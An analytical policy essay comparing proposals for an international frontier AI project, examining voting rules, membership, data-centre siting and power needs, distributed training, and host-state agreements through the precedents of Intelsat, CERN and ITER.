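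The European Union pays about 45 percent of ITER's construction cost and the other six members about 9 percent each. The ITER agreement, annexed to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), requires all seven to agree on the Director-General, the total budget, the division of costs, new members, amendments and the voting weights. On most other matters, members try to reach consensus and, if that fails, vote with weights that reflect what each contributes. Decisions on safety and licensing need the consent of the EU as host.

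Paying five times as much as anyone else therefore gives the EU extra votes only on the less important questions. Giving every member a veto over the total budget may be tolerable for a reactor with an agreed design. It would be much worse for a frontier AI facility, since Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading training run will rise thirteenfold between 2025 and 2028. The facility would have to keep asking all its members for more money, and any one of them could refuse or demand something in return. ITER's members can approve a budget range in advance, but few parliaments would approve one wide enough to cover such an increase.

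At Intelsat, a single percentage, called the quota, set each member's share of the costs, ownership and votes. According to Forethought's history of the organisation, negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls of more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American share because of calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. A government could hold its quota itself or name a telecoms operator to hold it. The United States named a private company, Comsat, which cast the American votes.

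### How Intelsat limited its largest member

Forethought gives the opening American share as 60.1 percent. When new members joined, all the founders' quotas shrank in proportion, but newcomers together could never hold more than 17 percent. Forethought concludes that the American share could not fall below 50.5 percent. These figures are inconsistent, because cutting the founders' quotas to 83 percent of their original size would leave the United States with 60.1 × 0.83 = 49.9 percent, just short of a majority. The treaty's annex, in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists the American quota as 61.0, which gives a floor of 50.6 percent. Forethought's 60.1 is therefore probably 61.0 with two digits swapped.

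The governing committee had to try for unanimity, and it usually succeeded. When it failed, a majority of the votes cast was enough for ordinary decisions, so the United States could decide them alone. For fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, budgets, prices, large contracts and launches, the members in favour needed a total at least 12.5 points higher than the vote of the largest member. In practice, nothing could pass without the United States, which needed at least 12.5 points from its partners for these decisions.

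The quotas in the treaty show why the negotiators chose that number. The fifteen European signatories held 30.5 points, and Canada, Japan and Australia held 8.5. The Europeans could block a decision by voting together, because the other three could not supply the 12.5 points needed. But if the committee went 60 days without agreeing on the type of satellite, a budget item, a contract or a launch, the threshold fell to 8.5, exactly what Canada, Japan and Australia had. This lower threshold applied only to the first satellites and to basic global coverage. The Europeans could therefore delay the initial system by two months but not stop it, and they kept a veto over much of what came later.

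That veto depended on the membership staying small. Once newcomers held about 4.4 percent of the votes, the United States could in principle collect 12.5 points without any European votes. New members were a greater risk to the Europeans than to the Americans, because the 17 percent cap protected the American majority but not the European veto.

The permanent agreements limited the United States more directly by capping its votes at 40 percent, however much it used the system, and by creating an assembly in which every country had one vote, alongside a board whose members voted by share. According to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), the agreements could take effect only once two-thirds of the states in the interim arrangement had accepted them, and those states had to hold at least two-thirds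 of the quotas. The United States could still block the change, but it could not impose one with only a few large partners.

### The arithmetic of MacAskill's plan

MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", published by Forethought, also ties votes to ownership. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not trained frontier models without permission or attacked members. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

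Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. A two-thirds majority would be needed for major decisions, including which company builds the models, what values the models must follow, when to deploy them and whether to release their weights. Budgets and access prices are not listed as major decisions, so the United States could decide alone how large the training runs should be and what everyone else pays to use the models. Intelsat required allied votes on both budgets and prices.

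If all the equity carries votes, a major decision needs 66.7 points, so the United States needs 14.7 more than it holds. The other founders have 15 between them, so almost all of them would have to agree if nobody else supported the proposal. Together the nine founders hold 67 points, just enough to pass any decision, which is presumably why MacAskill chose these numbers.

The calculation changes if some of the equity has no vote. Companies that buy shares cannot vote, and leaving their shares out of the total makes everyone else's larger. The 10 percent for countries in good standing may not carry votes either, since the draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership only. The four extreme cases look like this:

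| Equity that carries votes | Voting points | US share of the vote | Points the US needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All except the 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders' equity only | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The United States would have two-thirds of the vote by itself once 22 points of equity carried no vote. If the 10 percent carried none, that would happen when companies bought just 12 of the 23 points for sale. It could also happen at the start, before any company bought a share, because all 23 points would be unsold. Unless the treaty counted unsold equity in the total, the United States could choose the developer and the models' values by itself before other countries had bought in.

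To guard against this, MacAskill's main text would also require two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. The United States would have to persuade five of its eight partners, and any four of them could block it, however the equity was divided. But the draft treaty in the appendix omits this rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes by share.

The omission matters a great deal because amending the treaty is a major decision under the draft, so a United States with two-thirds of the vote could do it alone. It could, for example, remove the rule that the models must not be loyal to any single country. This could not happen at CERN, where every member has to accept an amendment. Negotiators could easily close the gap by restoring the founders' rule, or by copying Intelsat and requiring a fixed number of points beyond the largest member's own vote.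 Either change would help the allies more than a few extra percent of equity.

The board of governors would consist of countries with more than 1 percent of the investment. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15 points according to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get far less than 1 percent and would have no seat. Intelsat let small members combine their quotas to reach the 1.5 percent needed for a seat, and the same arrangement would work here.

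### Which countries to admit

MacAskill wants a coalition of democracies to govern the project. Forethought gives two main reasons. The first is that few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so a typical member is unlikely to try. The second is that each country fears domination by the others, so it will insist on checks that a single government might never impose on itself. Both are plausible, but the second depends on the checks working, and the draft treaty's voting rule may not provide any. MacAskill concedes that such a small group is unrepresentative and unfair to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get some international control.

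The 10 percent of equity for countries in good standing is meant to make this more acceptable. Half of it would be divided equally among countries and half by population. Under that formula, China, with about 17 percent of the world's people, would receive around 0.9 percent of the equity, and a small state less than 0.03 percent. Countries in good standing would also be promised a "fair share" of newly valuable resources, but the draft does not define that term.

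If AGI made the organisation worth many trillions of dollars, even these small shares could be worth more than many poor countries' present income. They might be a good deal for a country that could never have built AGI, but giving up frontier training for 0.9 percent looks like a very bad deal for China. MacAskill and Hadshar argued in their earlier paper for Forethought that members should share benefits widely, partly to avoid completely dominating other states, particularly nuclear-armed ones. A dividend does little to ease the fear of being dominated. It is also insecure, because whether a country is in good standing is another major decision, which on some counts the United States could take alone.

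China could do better as a member, though not as a founder, since MacAskill assumes the United States would refuse. A willing applicant would be admitted unless a major decision kept it out. This is far more open than CERN or ITER, where one member can veto a newcomer. China would have a voice and a share of the profits, but even if it bought all 23 points for sale and won the support of every country in good standing, the group would have 33 points, a third of a point too few to block a major decision.

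If China stays out and keeps training frontier models, the members have a head start at best, which is a serious problem for a plan whose main purpose is a monopoly on AGI. MacAskill relies on the threatened loss of AI-related trade to change China's mind. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, similarly says that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing can make such an agreement work without every country joining. Control of chips is probably the best available means of pressure, but it works much better against a country that is only starting out than against one that already has 15 percent of the world's AI compute.

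The proposals for bridge powers exclude both the United States and China. *Building CERN for AI*, by CFG, suggests tiers of membership, so that the institution could grow without giving every new member its most sensitive technology. Two independent expert boards would advise on its mission and on deployment, but the member states would keep ultimate control. CFG favours a Joint Undertaking, a legal form that already exists in the EU treaties.

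No single member would dominate such a group, so it could probably manage with fairly simple voting rules. Its weakness is how little compute it would have. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* says countries outside the United States and China have "substantial computing infrastructure", but figures from Abecassis and colleagues put their combined share of the world's AI compute at about 10 percent. Adding members cannot by itself make the group a match for either country, even if the members share the early, general stage of training, as Abecassis and colleagues suggest.

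A wider membership makes a monopoly more credible, but it also makes decisions harder to reach. This is a reason to admit most countries later, with restricted access, as MacAskill and Hadshar suggest. Intelsat also grew in stages, but its later members were joining a telephone network. A country that joined an AGI project late might find that the founders had already made the decisions it cared about most.

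### A laboratory owned by the United States and China

Goldstein and Salib begin with the two countries that everyone else finds hardest to combine. Neither country would trust the other to share its best model, and their joint laboratory is meant to solve this problem. They think it can do so only if the laboratory is the best in the world, so that a country with access to its models knows it is at the frontier.

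To keep that position, the laboratory would offer the highest pay and build the world's largest stock of compute. American and Chinese researchers would share ideas freely. Companies normally try to prevent ideas from leaking, but here the exchange would help both owners.

This would make a secret competitor harder to build. If most of the best researchers in both countries worked together, each government might also notice when a group of them disappeared.

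A cheating government would already have the joint laboratory's best model and could secretly train it further instead of building a competitor from scratch. It would need only a small improvement to pull ahead, and its partner would have paid for half of the model it started from. By design, the joint laboratory removes the cost of catching up, but it also makes pulling ahead much cheaper.

The roughly equal split of compute for inference adds to the problem. Goldstein and Salib's reason for it is sound, since a country with 10,000 times less compute than another could run only a ten-thousandth as many copies of the same model. But the chips that run a model can usually train one too. The split would give each government a large stock of hardware it could use for a secret training run, so inspectors would still need to verify what happens outside the shared laboratory.

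Persuading the US government to accept an equal split would also be very hard. By Abecassis and colleagues' figures, the United States has five times as much AI compute as China. Equalising existing capacity would mean giving China about 40 percent of US chips, most of which belong to private companies. Letting China catch up by building more would be less painful, but the United States would have to let China have the chips and slow its own purchases in the meantime. A fivefold gap is also far smaller than the 10,000-fold gap in the example, and Goldstein and Salib do not explain how much inequality would still be safe.

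The proposal also has no voting rule. With two equal owners, each would have a veto, and a disagreement over whether to pause would deadlock the laboratory. Either government could then leave with a copy of the weights. A neutral chair or a panel of experts could break ties on technical questions, but either government seems unlikely to accept an outsider's casting vote on something it considered vital to its survival. Everyone else would have no say, since the proposal protects the two superpowers from each other but does not protect third countries from them.

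The proposal is still valuable because it addresses China's security. The other plans offer China money, access or a minority vote, none of which would reassure a government that feared military defeat. Goldstein and Salib would give China the same model as its rival gets. Their argument depends on the two countries being able to monitor large training runs well enough to catch a secret one. Without such monitoring, the laboratory might still build trust between researchers, but it would not end the race.

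### Open shareholding instead of a new organisation

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) doubts that states need a new organisation. Instead, one or more of the companies already developing frontier AI would sell shares as widely as possible, including to rival governments and their citizens, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them, single them out for punitive taxes or force foreign owners to sell.

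Bostrom argues mainly on practical grounds that company law and property rights already exist and have survived many tests, whereas a treaty organisation for AGI would be slow to set up and untried. Private investors could supply much of the money. Powerful people in many countries would own shares, which would give them a personal reason to resist a government takeover. Multinational companies sometimes bring in prominent local families as partners for the same reason when they invest in unstable countries. Bostrom also thinks a "CERN for AGI" would be very hard to secure, because its staff would come from all over the world and some might have diplomatic protection.

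However, wide ownership does not guarantee wide control. Bostrom sketches three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the first class. The other two might be limited to citizens of countries that accept common rules for AI, with the 1,000-vote class reserved for founders and other key parties. The numbers are illustrative, but if one share in a thousand carried 1,000 votes and the rest carried one each, the owners of the 1,000-vote shares would have just over half the votes.

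Bostrom argues that open shareholding would still be fairer than a nationalised American project. He compares them by Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. The comparison is fair, but a purely American project is easy to beat on equality. The same calculation for MacAskill's plan, leaving out the equity for sale and assuming that each country's citizens benefit equally, gives about 0.8. By this measure, an international organisation that reserves something for every country is more equal than a stock market, where people without savings get nothing unless a government or charity invests for them.

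Critics have also doubted that the United States would keep its promises to foreign shareholders. Foreign investors still buy American bonds and shares in large quantities, which suggests that they trust American property law more than American diplomacy. But the government would be far more tempted to break its promises over an AGI company than over an ordinary one. Bostrom acknowledges that an AGI company might earn enormous profits, employ few people and be blamed for job losses elsewhere, which would make it an attractive political target. American law already lets the government block foreign stakes in sensitive companies or restrict the owners' votes and access to information. Open investment would require Washington to give up some of these powers just as the companies became most important to its security. Bostrom suggests placing data centres and intellectual property abroad, so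 that a government could not seize the whole company.

Even if the promise held, the United States could forbid the company to sell its best models to China without violating any shareholder's rights. Chinese investors might then own a fifth of a company whose best models their country could not use. Bostrom's aim is realistic but modest. He accepts that rivals would probably continue their own projects, and claims only that a stake in the American one might make those projects somewhat less urgent.

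Other critics object that the founders and early investors of AI companies would keep huge stakes, although some people think they have made the world more dangerous. Governments could respond with higher taxes on very large gains, which would fit the arrangement as long as they stopped well short of confiscation. The effect on safety is harder to fix with taxes. Shareholders lose money when a company pauses, so spreading shares among the world's governments and elites would give more of them a reason to oppose a pause. Defenders can reply that either the company or the host government could stop a dangerous AI model, whereas only the government could stop one in a nationalised project. But other governments would have no such power as states. They would have only the votes their shares carry, and investors who want the company to go faster could outvote them on safety.

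Bostrom grants that an Intelsat for AGI could have more legitimacy than a foreign company, and that other countries might prefer it because the United States would tax a company's profits before the company paid foreign shareholders. He also points out that governments do not have to choose at once, since a company could sell shares under ordinary law now and a treaty could later strengthen its owners' rights and add common safety rules. This would be quicker than founding an organisation first, but foreign governments would have to negotiate the treaty after the company had grown powerful, and their only leverage would be their shares and their markets.

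## Where the facility would stand

Whatever its share of the vote, the host government can ignore the result and cut off power to the data centres or send in the police. The choice of site therefore determines who could take the models by force. That choice also depends on things a treaty cannot change, such as how much spare electricity a region has.

### The site plans

Hausenloy and colleagues want a single site for MAGIC, so that overseers can watch all advanced AI development at once and stop a training run that shows signs of danger. They would put it in a neutral country and suggest Singapore, because it has technical expertise, a technocratic government, political stability and good relations with both the United States and China. As a fallback, they accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. That would let researchers try more approaches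 but would somewhat weaken security and control. They also think researchers would not have to move to one place, since they can do much of the work remotely. This is hard to reconcile with their plan to keep the facility's systems off the internet, because anyone who worked directly on the most advanced models would probably have to live near the facility.

MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI would put half of its compute in the United States and half in other founding countries. Forethought's reasons for the American half are that Washington is more likely to join a project on its own soil and that US electricity is generally cheaper and easier to expand. If each of the eight other founders insisted on a site, the average one would hold about 6 percent of the total compute, and only the United States would have room for the largest training runs. The partners could instead agree on one or two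 shared sites, but they would then have to compete over the location. MacAskill relies on the shared kill switches to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once AGI exists.

The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* (2024), the forerunner of CFG's later plan, recommends one to five campuses connected by fast links. It expects governments to want some chips in every member state, partly because each wants a share and partly because clean electricity is scarce, but argues that spreading them out this way would waste public money. It cites an existing programme in which 16 EU countries set out to train language models together on less than €100 million.

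The staff and the chips do not have to be in the same place. The Centre for Future Generations would put the researchers in a large city that already has good transport and plenty of AI talent, and the chips wherever there is space, a strong internet connection and steady clean power, such as hydroelectric or nuclear. Its 2025 plan would keep the sensitive work in one central facility and spread the other programmes across partner institutions and several computing hubs, so that more countries benefit while the central facility can still be built in the best location.

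The Blueprint proposes a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states. Abecassis and colleagues' main reason is that researchers are more productive in a large group. They see little problem with spreading the chips more widely.

Deterrence is another reason to prefer few, remote sites. If governments want to deter one another from capturing a facility by threatening to destroy it, the threat will be credible only if carrying it out would kill few people. A desert or the far north would meet that condition, but few leading researchers want to live there. Putting the offices elsewhere would solve most of that problem, though not for a facility as isolated as MAGIC.

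### Electricity, cooling and construction

The 2024 plan estimates that a European institution would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to compete with the leading companies by 2026. Each superchip combines two AI chips with one ordinary processor. A rack holds 36 superchips, according to NVIDIA's *DGX GB200*, and a full rack draws about 120 kilowatts (kW), according to NVIDIA's *Hardware*. The facility would therefore need 200,000 ÷ 36 ≈ 5,556 racks, which would draw 5,556 × 120 kW ≈ 667 megawatts (MW).

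Cooling and power conversion also use electricity. The Centre for Future Generations assumes that a site draws 1.25 times what its computers use, which brings the total to about 833 MW, more than four times CERN's peak draw.

The Centre budgeted for only 470 MW of computing equipment, or 2.35 kW per superchip. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Fully-Enabled Blackwell B200 GPUs Consume Up To 1200W* gives a maximum of 2.7 kW for the superchip alone, excluding switches, storage and fans. Chips do not always run at their maximum, so 470 MW may be a fair average, but builders have to size the grid connection and cooling for the peak. At the Centre's rate of €14 million per megawatt, buildings for 667 MW would cost about €2.8 billion more than the Centre planned.

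*The largest AI data centers by power capacity* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, measured by the power available to computing equipment, excluding cooling. Epoch AI elsewhere gives a higher figure for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which would put it first.

| Site | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin, planned for 2028 | 2,263 MW |
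| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| SpaceXAI Colossus 2 | 946 or 1,246 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 MW |
| The Centre's 200,000 superchips on one site | 667 MW |
| The same superchips on five sites | 133 MW each |

On a single site, the European facility would be in the same class as the largest sites of 2026, so the Centre's estimate of what it would take to compete that year was about right, at least for electricity. If the facility were divided among five campuses, each would have about an eighth of New Carlisle's power. It would also fall behind quickly, because Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months, faster than power because newer chips do more with each watt.

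A large country could supply the 833 MW that the Centre's facility would need. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that American AI data centres will need up to 30,000 MW by late 2027, and equates this to about 25 percent of power generation in Japan, 50 percent in France and 90 percent in the United Kingdom. By the same measure, the Centre's facility would take 0.7 percent in Japan, 1.4 percent in France and 2.5 percent in the United Kingdom. Delivering that much power to one place is harder. interface's *From Chips to Grids* describes large computing clusters as power system assets in their own right, because they concentrate hundreds of megawatts of demand at a single point on a European grid already under strain.

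Most of the obvious neutral hosts are small countries, which have less room on their grids. Singapore uses between 6,000 and 7,000 MW on average, so the facility would add about an eighth to the country's demand. Singapore also stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, largely because of the electricity they use. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA, Four Partners Plan 200,000+ GPUs in Israel by 2030* (2026) reports a proposed limit of 200 MW per site in Israel. Under such a limit, the Centre's facility would need at least four sites, or five if the limit included cooling.

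Almost all the electricity a rack uses turns into heat. Air alone cannot carry 120 kW away from a single cabinet, so Nvidia's racks run liquid through metal plates on the processors, and the site must then release the heat outdoors. In a cold climate, outside air does much of the cooling without chillers. Singapore is hot and humid all year, so a site there would need more chillers and more electricity to run them. A site in Canada, Norway or Sweden would be cheaper to cool and have plenty of hydroelectric power nearby, but all three countries belong to NATO, so none is neutral.

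Construction can be quick once a developer has permission and a grid connection. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* reports that a Chinese developer delivered the first 120 MW of its campus in a year, nearly the capacity of one of the Centre for Future Generations' five sites. Permission takes much longer in Europe, where the Centre says data centre permits often take over 48 months. At the recent pace, the record for computing capacity at one site would double almost seven times in that period. The Centre proposes special zones with land approved in advance and a legal limit of 180 days for all permits. A joint facility could require similar terms from its host, with good reason, since Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, call late delivery of infrastructure a chronic problem in the EU.

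The facility would also face a queue for chips. According to the 2024 plan, Google DeepMind alone had ordered at least 400,000 GB200s, twice what the whole European institution would need. A buyer without a long record of large orders would have to wait or persuade Nvidia to put it ahead of such customers.

### Training one model in several places

Using several smaller sites would put less strain on any one grid, but the sites would need to be able to work on the same model. The Centre for Future Generations argues that training across widely separated sites is far too inefficient, while Abecassis and colleagues, writing a year later, expect concentrated compute to keep only a "marginal" performance advantage.

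The difficulty comes from how training works. Each group of chips processes different text and calculates how to adjust the model's weights. The groups then combine their adjustments so that they all start the next step with the same model. Combining them is fast within one site. By NVIDIA's figures, the network ports of a single rack can together carry 28.8 terabits per second. That is roughly the capacity of a modern pair of long-distance optical fibres, and the facility would have more than 5,000 racks.

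An example shows how much data distant sites would have to send each other. For a model with a trillion weights and two bytes per adjustment, a full set of adjustments is 16 terabits. If a training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange adjustments after every step, each has to send 1.6 terabits per second continuously. Exchanging adjustments only once every 500 steps lowers the average to 3.2 gigabits per second, which an ordinary commercial line can handle.

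Developers have made both approaches work. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several data centres with very fast links between them. In the same year, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites average their changes. In tests on small models, DiLoCo with eight groups of chips performed as well as ordinary training while exchanging 500 times less data. The start-up Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo in 2024 to train a model with 10 billion weights on three continents.

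That run processed about a trillion word fragments. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each fragment, so the run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, around one three-hundredth of the estimate for GPT-4. It showed that the method works over great distances but did not test it at frontier scale. The same is true of the Franco-British project that Abecassis and colleagues cite, in which computing centres train on their own data and share only the resulting updates. Abecassis and colleagues would use cross-border training for the early, general stage and leave specialised training and inference to individual sites.

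The Centre's 2024 warning now looks too strong for a handful of large sites with good links between them, though it still applies to chips spread thinly across twenty countries. Several campuses could be useful even without any links. The Centre estimated that each of its five could have trained a model as large as those the leading companies were developing in 2024, so they could have worked on five different projects.

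Security is a better argument for a single site. Methods like DiLoCo save bandwidth by giving every site a full copy of the model. Any host government could then seize the whole model, and a thief could target the least secure site. This would also weaken one of the safeguards MacAskill proposes, encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founding members so that nobody can use them unless two-thirds agree. The chips at each site need the weights in usable form during training, so the safeguard would work only if the chips could hide them from whoever controlled the building. Developers can also split a model so that no site holds all of it, but then the sites have to exchange data constantly over very fast links.

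The advantage of using several sites is that a fire, an attack or a hostile host at one of them cannot end the project. That may be worth the extra risk of theft if the goal is independence from a larger power, but theft matters more if the goal is to keep dangerous models from spreading.

### How CERN and ITER chose their sites

Four places competed to host CERN: Geneva, Copenhagen, Arnhem in the Netherlands, and a site near Paris. Geneva was central, Switzerland had stayed out of the war, and the city already hosted many international organisations. The provisional council chose it in October 1952. Some local people feared that a nuclear laboratory would endanger the city or compromise Swiss neutrality, and forced a referendum in June 1953, which the laboratory's supporters won by 16,539 votes to 7,332. Copenhagen hosted CERN's theory group until 1957.

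The second contest went less smoothly. In the 1960s CERN planned a much larger accelerator at a new laboratory, and several members offered land for it, but they could not agree on a site. In 1970 John Adams, who was leading the project, proposed building the machine next to the existing laboratory, where the old accelerator could feed particles into it. This was cheaper and gave no country a new laboratory, and the members approved it in early 1971.

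ITER had four candidate sites by 2003: Clarington in Canada, Vandellòs in Spain, Cadarache in France and Rokkasho in Japan. The EU chose Cadarache over Vandellòs in November 2003 and gave Spain the agency that manages Europe's contribution to the project. Canada then withdrew. In December the six parties split evenly, with China and Russia supporting the European site and the United States and South Korea supporting the Japanese one. Many Europeans suspected that the United States was punishing France for opposing the invasion of Iraq.

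The deadlock lasted eighteen months. Japan gave way in June 2005, in return for a generous package:

- The EU would pay half of the construction cost, and each of the others 10 percent. (India joined later, which lowered these shares slightly.)
- Japan would get 20 percent of the staff posts, twice its share of the cost.
- The EU would pass on some of its own manufacturing work, so that Japanese companies would make about 20 percent of the parts.
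- The EU would support a Japanese candidate for Director-General. The first two were both Japanese.
- The EU would help to pay for further fusion research in Japan, some of it at Rokkasho. Its contribution came to about €340 million.

A country therefore has to pay to host a single site, and the bargaining takes time. Eighteen months of bargaining was tolerable for a reactor that would take decades, but at the pace of the last two years, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre would grow about sixfold in that time.

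An AI facility could offer similar compensation to members that don't host its chips, such as senior posts, guaranteed computing time, or the facility's offices. The best compensation may be letting members run the finished model in their own data centres, much as each Intelsat member had its own ground stations. But Japan was giving up jobs, contracts and prestige, all of which the EU could replace. A country that lets a rival host a frontier model also gives that rival the best chance to seize it. Extra posts cannot make up for this risk, so the compensation would have to include safeguards against the host.

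Europe's gigafactories show that competition to host a facility can be strong even when several are planned. OODA Loop reports that 16 EU countries submitted 76 expressions of interest covering 60 possible sites. The bids are small by American standards. Lockwood lists a joint Spanish and Portuguese bid that would start at 54 MW and might grow to 179 MW, and a French bid that aims for 200 MW across several clusters.

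Adams's solution of building at an existing site would save the most time. A group led by the United States would expand one of the big American sites, roughly as MacAskill proposes for half of the compute. Europe would enlarge a site that already has a supercomputer and a strong grid connection, and compensate the countries that were not chosen.

### Neutral ground and American chips

Swiss neutrality served CERN well partly because CERN's members could build the accelerators themselves, so no outside country could block a new one by refusing to sell a part. A frontier AI facility would in practice depend on American chips, and the United States can require a licence to export them.

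A rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 shows what this could mean for a neutral host. As Lawfare describes it, 18 countries, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany, could buy American AI chips more or less freely. Most of the world faced a cap, and about 25 countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. The 18 were mostly American allies, while Singapore and Switzerland were capped. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, but a later administration could introduce a similar one.

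If its chip supply were cut off, the facility could keep using the chips it already had, but it would lose access to the next generation and would probably fall behind the frontier within a year or two. Washington would also have reason to distrust a neutral site that employed Chinese researchers, since US chip controls are mainly meant to keep the technology from China.

A neutral location therefore protects a facility from interference by its host country, but does not secure its supply of chips. If the United States were a member, the founding treaty could guarantee the export licences, and the guarantee would work equally well in a non-neutral country such as Canada or the Netherlands. If it were not a member, a neutral location would not help to secure them. Abecassis and colleagues accept that their plan assumes continued access to hardware that American companies largely control, and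 say that reducing this dependence would require a parallel investment in chip-making. They would also avoid a neutral site, because they want as little computing as possible to take place outside the member states or on foreign-owned machines, whose owners could tamper with the models or cut off the service.

Goldstein and Salib leave open where a laboratory owned jointly by the United States and China would stand. Neutral territory makes the most sense, because neither government is likely to accept a site that the other's police could enter. By joining, the United States would already have agreed to supply the chips, so the host would only need to be a country that both sides trusted and neither controlled, with most of a gigawatt of power to spare. Singapore would struggle to supply that much.

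## What the host state would agree to

A government has power over anything on its territory, including a data centre, unless it agrees to limit that power. It can do this in a host agreement, a treaty between an international organisation and the state where the organisation has its site. Grammatico-Vidal, in *The International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) International Organisation*, explains that states sign such treaties because, without special protection for the organisation, the host would dominate the other members.

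### The usual terms

CERN's agreement with Switzerland, the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l’Organisation Européenne* (1955), is short and fairly typical. Its main terms are:

- No Swiss official may enter CERN's land or buildings without the Director-General's express consent. CERN's archives and documents have similar protection.
- Nobody can take CERN to court unless its Council, or someone the Council authorises, waives this immunity. No public authority may search, requisition, confiscate or expropriate its property.
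- CERN pays no tax on its buildings or equipment, but it does pay for public services.
- Switzerland must make it easy for members' representatives, staff and invited visitors to enter and stay. For the representatives, this applies however bad Switzerland's relations with their country are.
- Staff are immune from Swiss courts for what they do in their jobs. The Director-General must lift this immunity if it obstructs justice and lifting it would not harm CERN.
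- A tribunal of three settles disputes. Each side appoints one member, and those two choose the third.
- Either side can ask to revise the agreement. If the talks fail, either can end it with two years' notice.

A treaty for an AI facility could copy most of this. The protection for documents might already cover a file of model weights, but the treaty should name them explicitly, since they would be the most valuable thing on the site.

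Under Article 26, nothing in CERN's agreement with Switzerland limits Switzerland's right to take all useful precautions for its own security. If Switzerland takes such precautions, it must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow to agree on how to protect CERN's interests. This exception has been easy to accept because a particle accelerator rarely threatens national security. But a government that hosted a very capable AI model could claim a security interest in almost everything the facility did, and the tribunal could rule on the claim only after the government had acted.

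### CERN and its two hosts

Geneva voters approved CERN in a June 1953 referendum and construction began in May 1954, but Switzerland and CERN did not sign a host agreement until June 1955. Building for a year without one was a small risk because there was little on the site except foundations. An AI facility would need its agreement in force before the first training run. It might also face a local vote, because a data centre that uses hundreds of megawatts competes with its neighbours for electricity and sometimes water.

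France became the second host when CERN outgrew its Swiss site. It first leased CERN 40 hectares for a token rent, and in 1971 promised 411 more for a larger accelerator (Taittinger, 1972, *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*). A revised agreement in 1972 extended CERN's legal status from the leased land to the whole of France. Officials still needed permission to enter CERN's buildings, fenced land and tunnels, but not the rest of the site. France also kept a security exception much like the Swiss one.

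The border runs through the site, and under the Swiss Federal Council's *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965), as later amended, each country's laws and police normally apply on its own side. In an emergency, police pursuing an offence may cross over, make an arrest and seize evidence, but must hand the suspect and the evidence to the other country's officers. They may use their weapons only in self-defence. The Director-General can also call in either country's police to keep order.

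A site on a border has some appeal for an AI facility, because neither host could occupy all of it without entering the other's territory. However, a border would protect a data centre less than it protects a collider, which is useless without its other half, because a host that seized only its own side of the data centre might still get a complete copy of the model.

Radiation safety was harder to divide, since the accelerators are one connected system and the two countries had different rules. CERN (2010) put a draft agreement to its Council that would replace the two sets of rules with a single arrangement. CERN writes its own safety rules, and the French and Swiss authorities certify that these protect people to the same standard as national law. The three parties meet at least twice a year, and inspectors visit on agreed dates, with extra visits if necessary. Either government may still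 ask CERN to suspend operations for security reasons. The parties signed the agreement in November 2010, and it took effect the following September, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française* (2010).

### ITER and French nuclear law

ITER has similar immunities but is subject to much more regulation. Article 14 of its founding agreement requires it, despite its immunities, to obey French law on health and safety, nuclear safety, radiation, licensing, the environment and protection against sabotage. Grammatico-Vidal contrasts ITER with CERN, which French law does not classify as a nuclear operator and which agreed instead to provide equivalent guarantees.

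France had to sign a separate treaty with ITER because the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) had joined on behalf of its member states. According to Grammatico-Vidal, it was unclear whether Euratom's signature alone could bind France on immunities, and French courts disregard immunities that have not properly become part of French law. The same problem could arise if the EU joined an AI facility as a single member and one of its member states hosted it.

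*Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2008) contains the text of the treaty. Officials generally need the Director-General's consent to enter, but the treaty treats consent as given for inspections that the two sides have agreed in advance. They agree on a minimum and maximum number, initially five to ten nuclear safety inspections a year, and some can be unannounced. Inspectors who find a problem can return until ITER has fixed it, and these visits do not count towards the maximum. The treaty also presumes consent in a fire or similar emergency.

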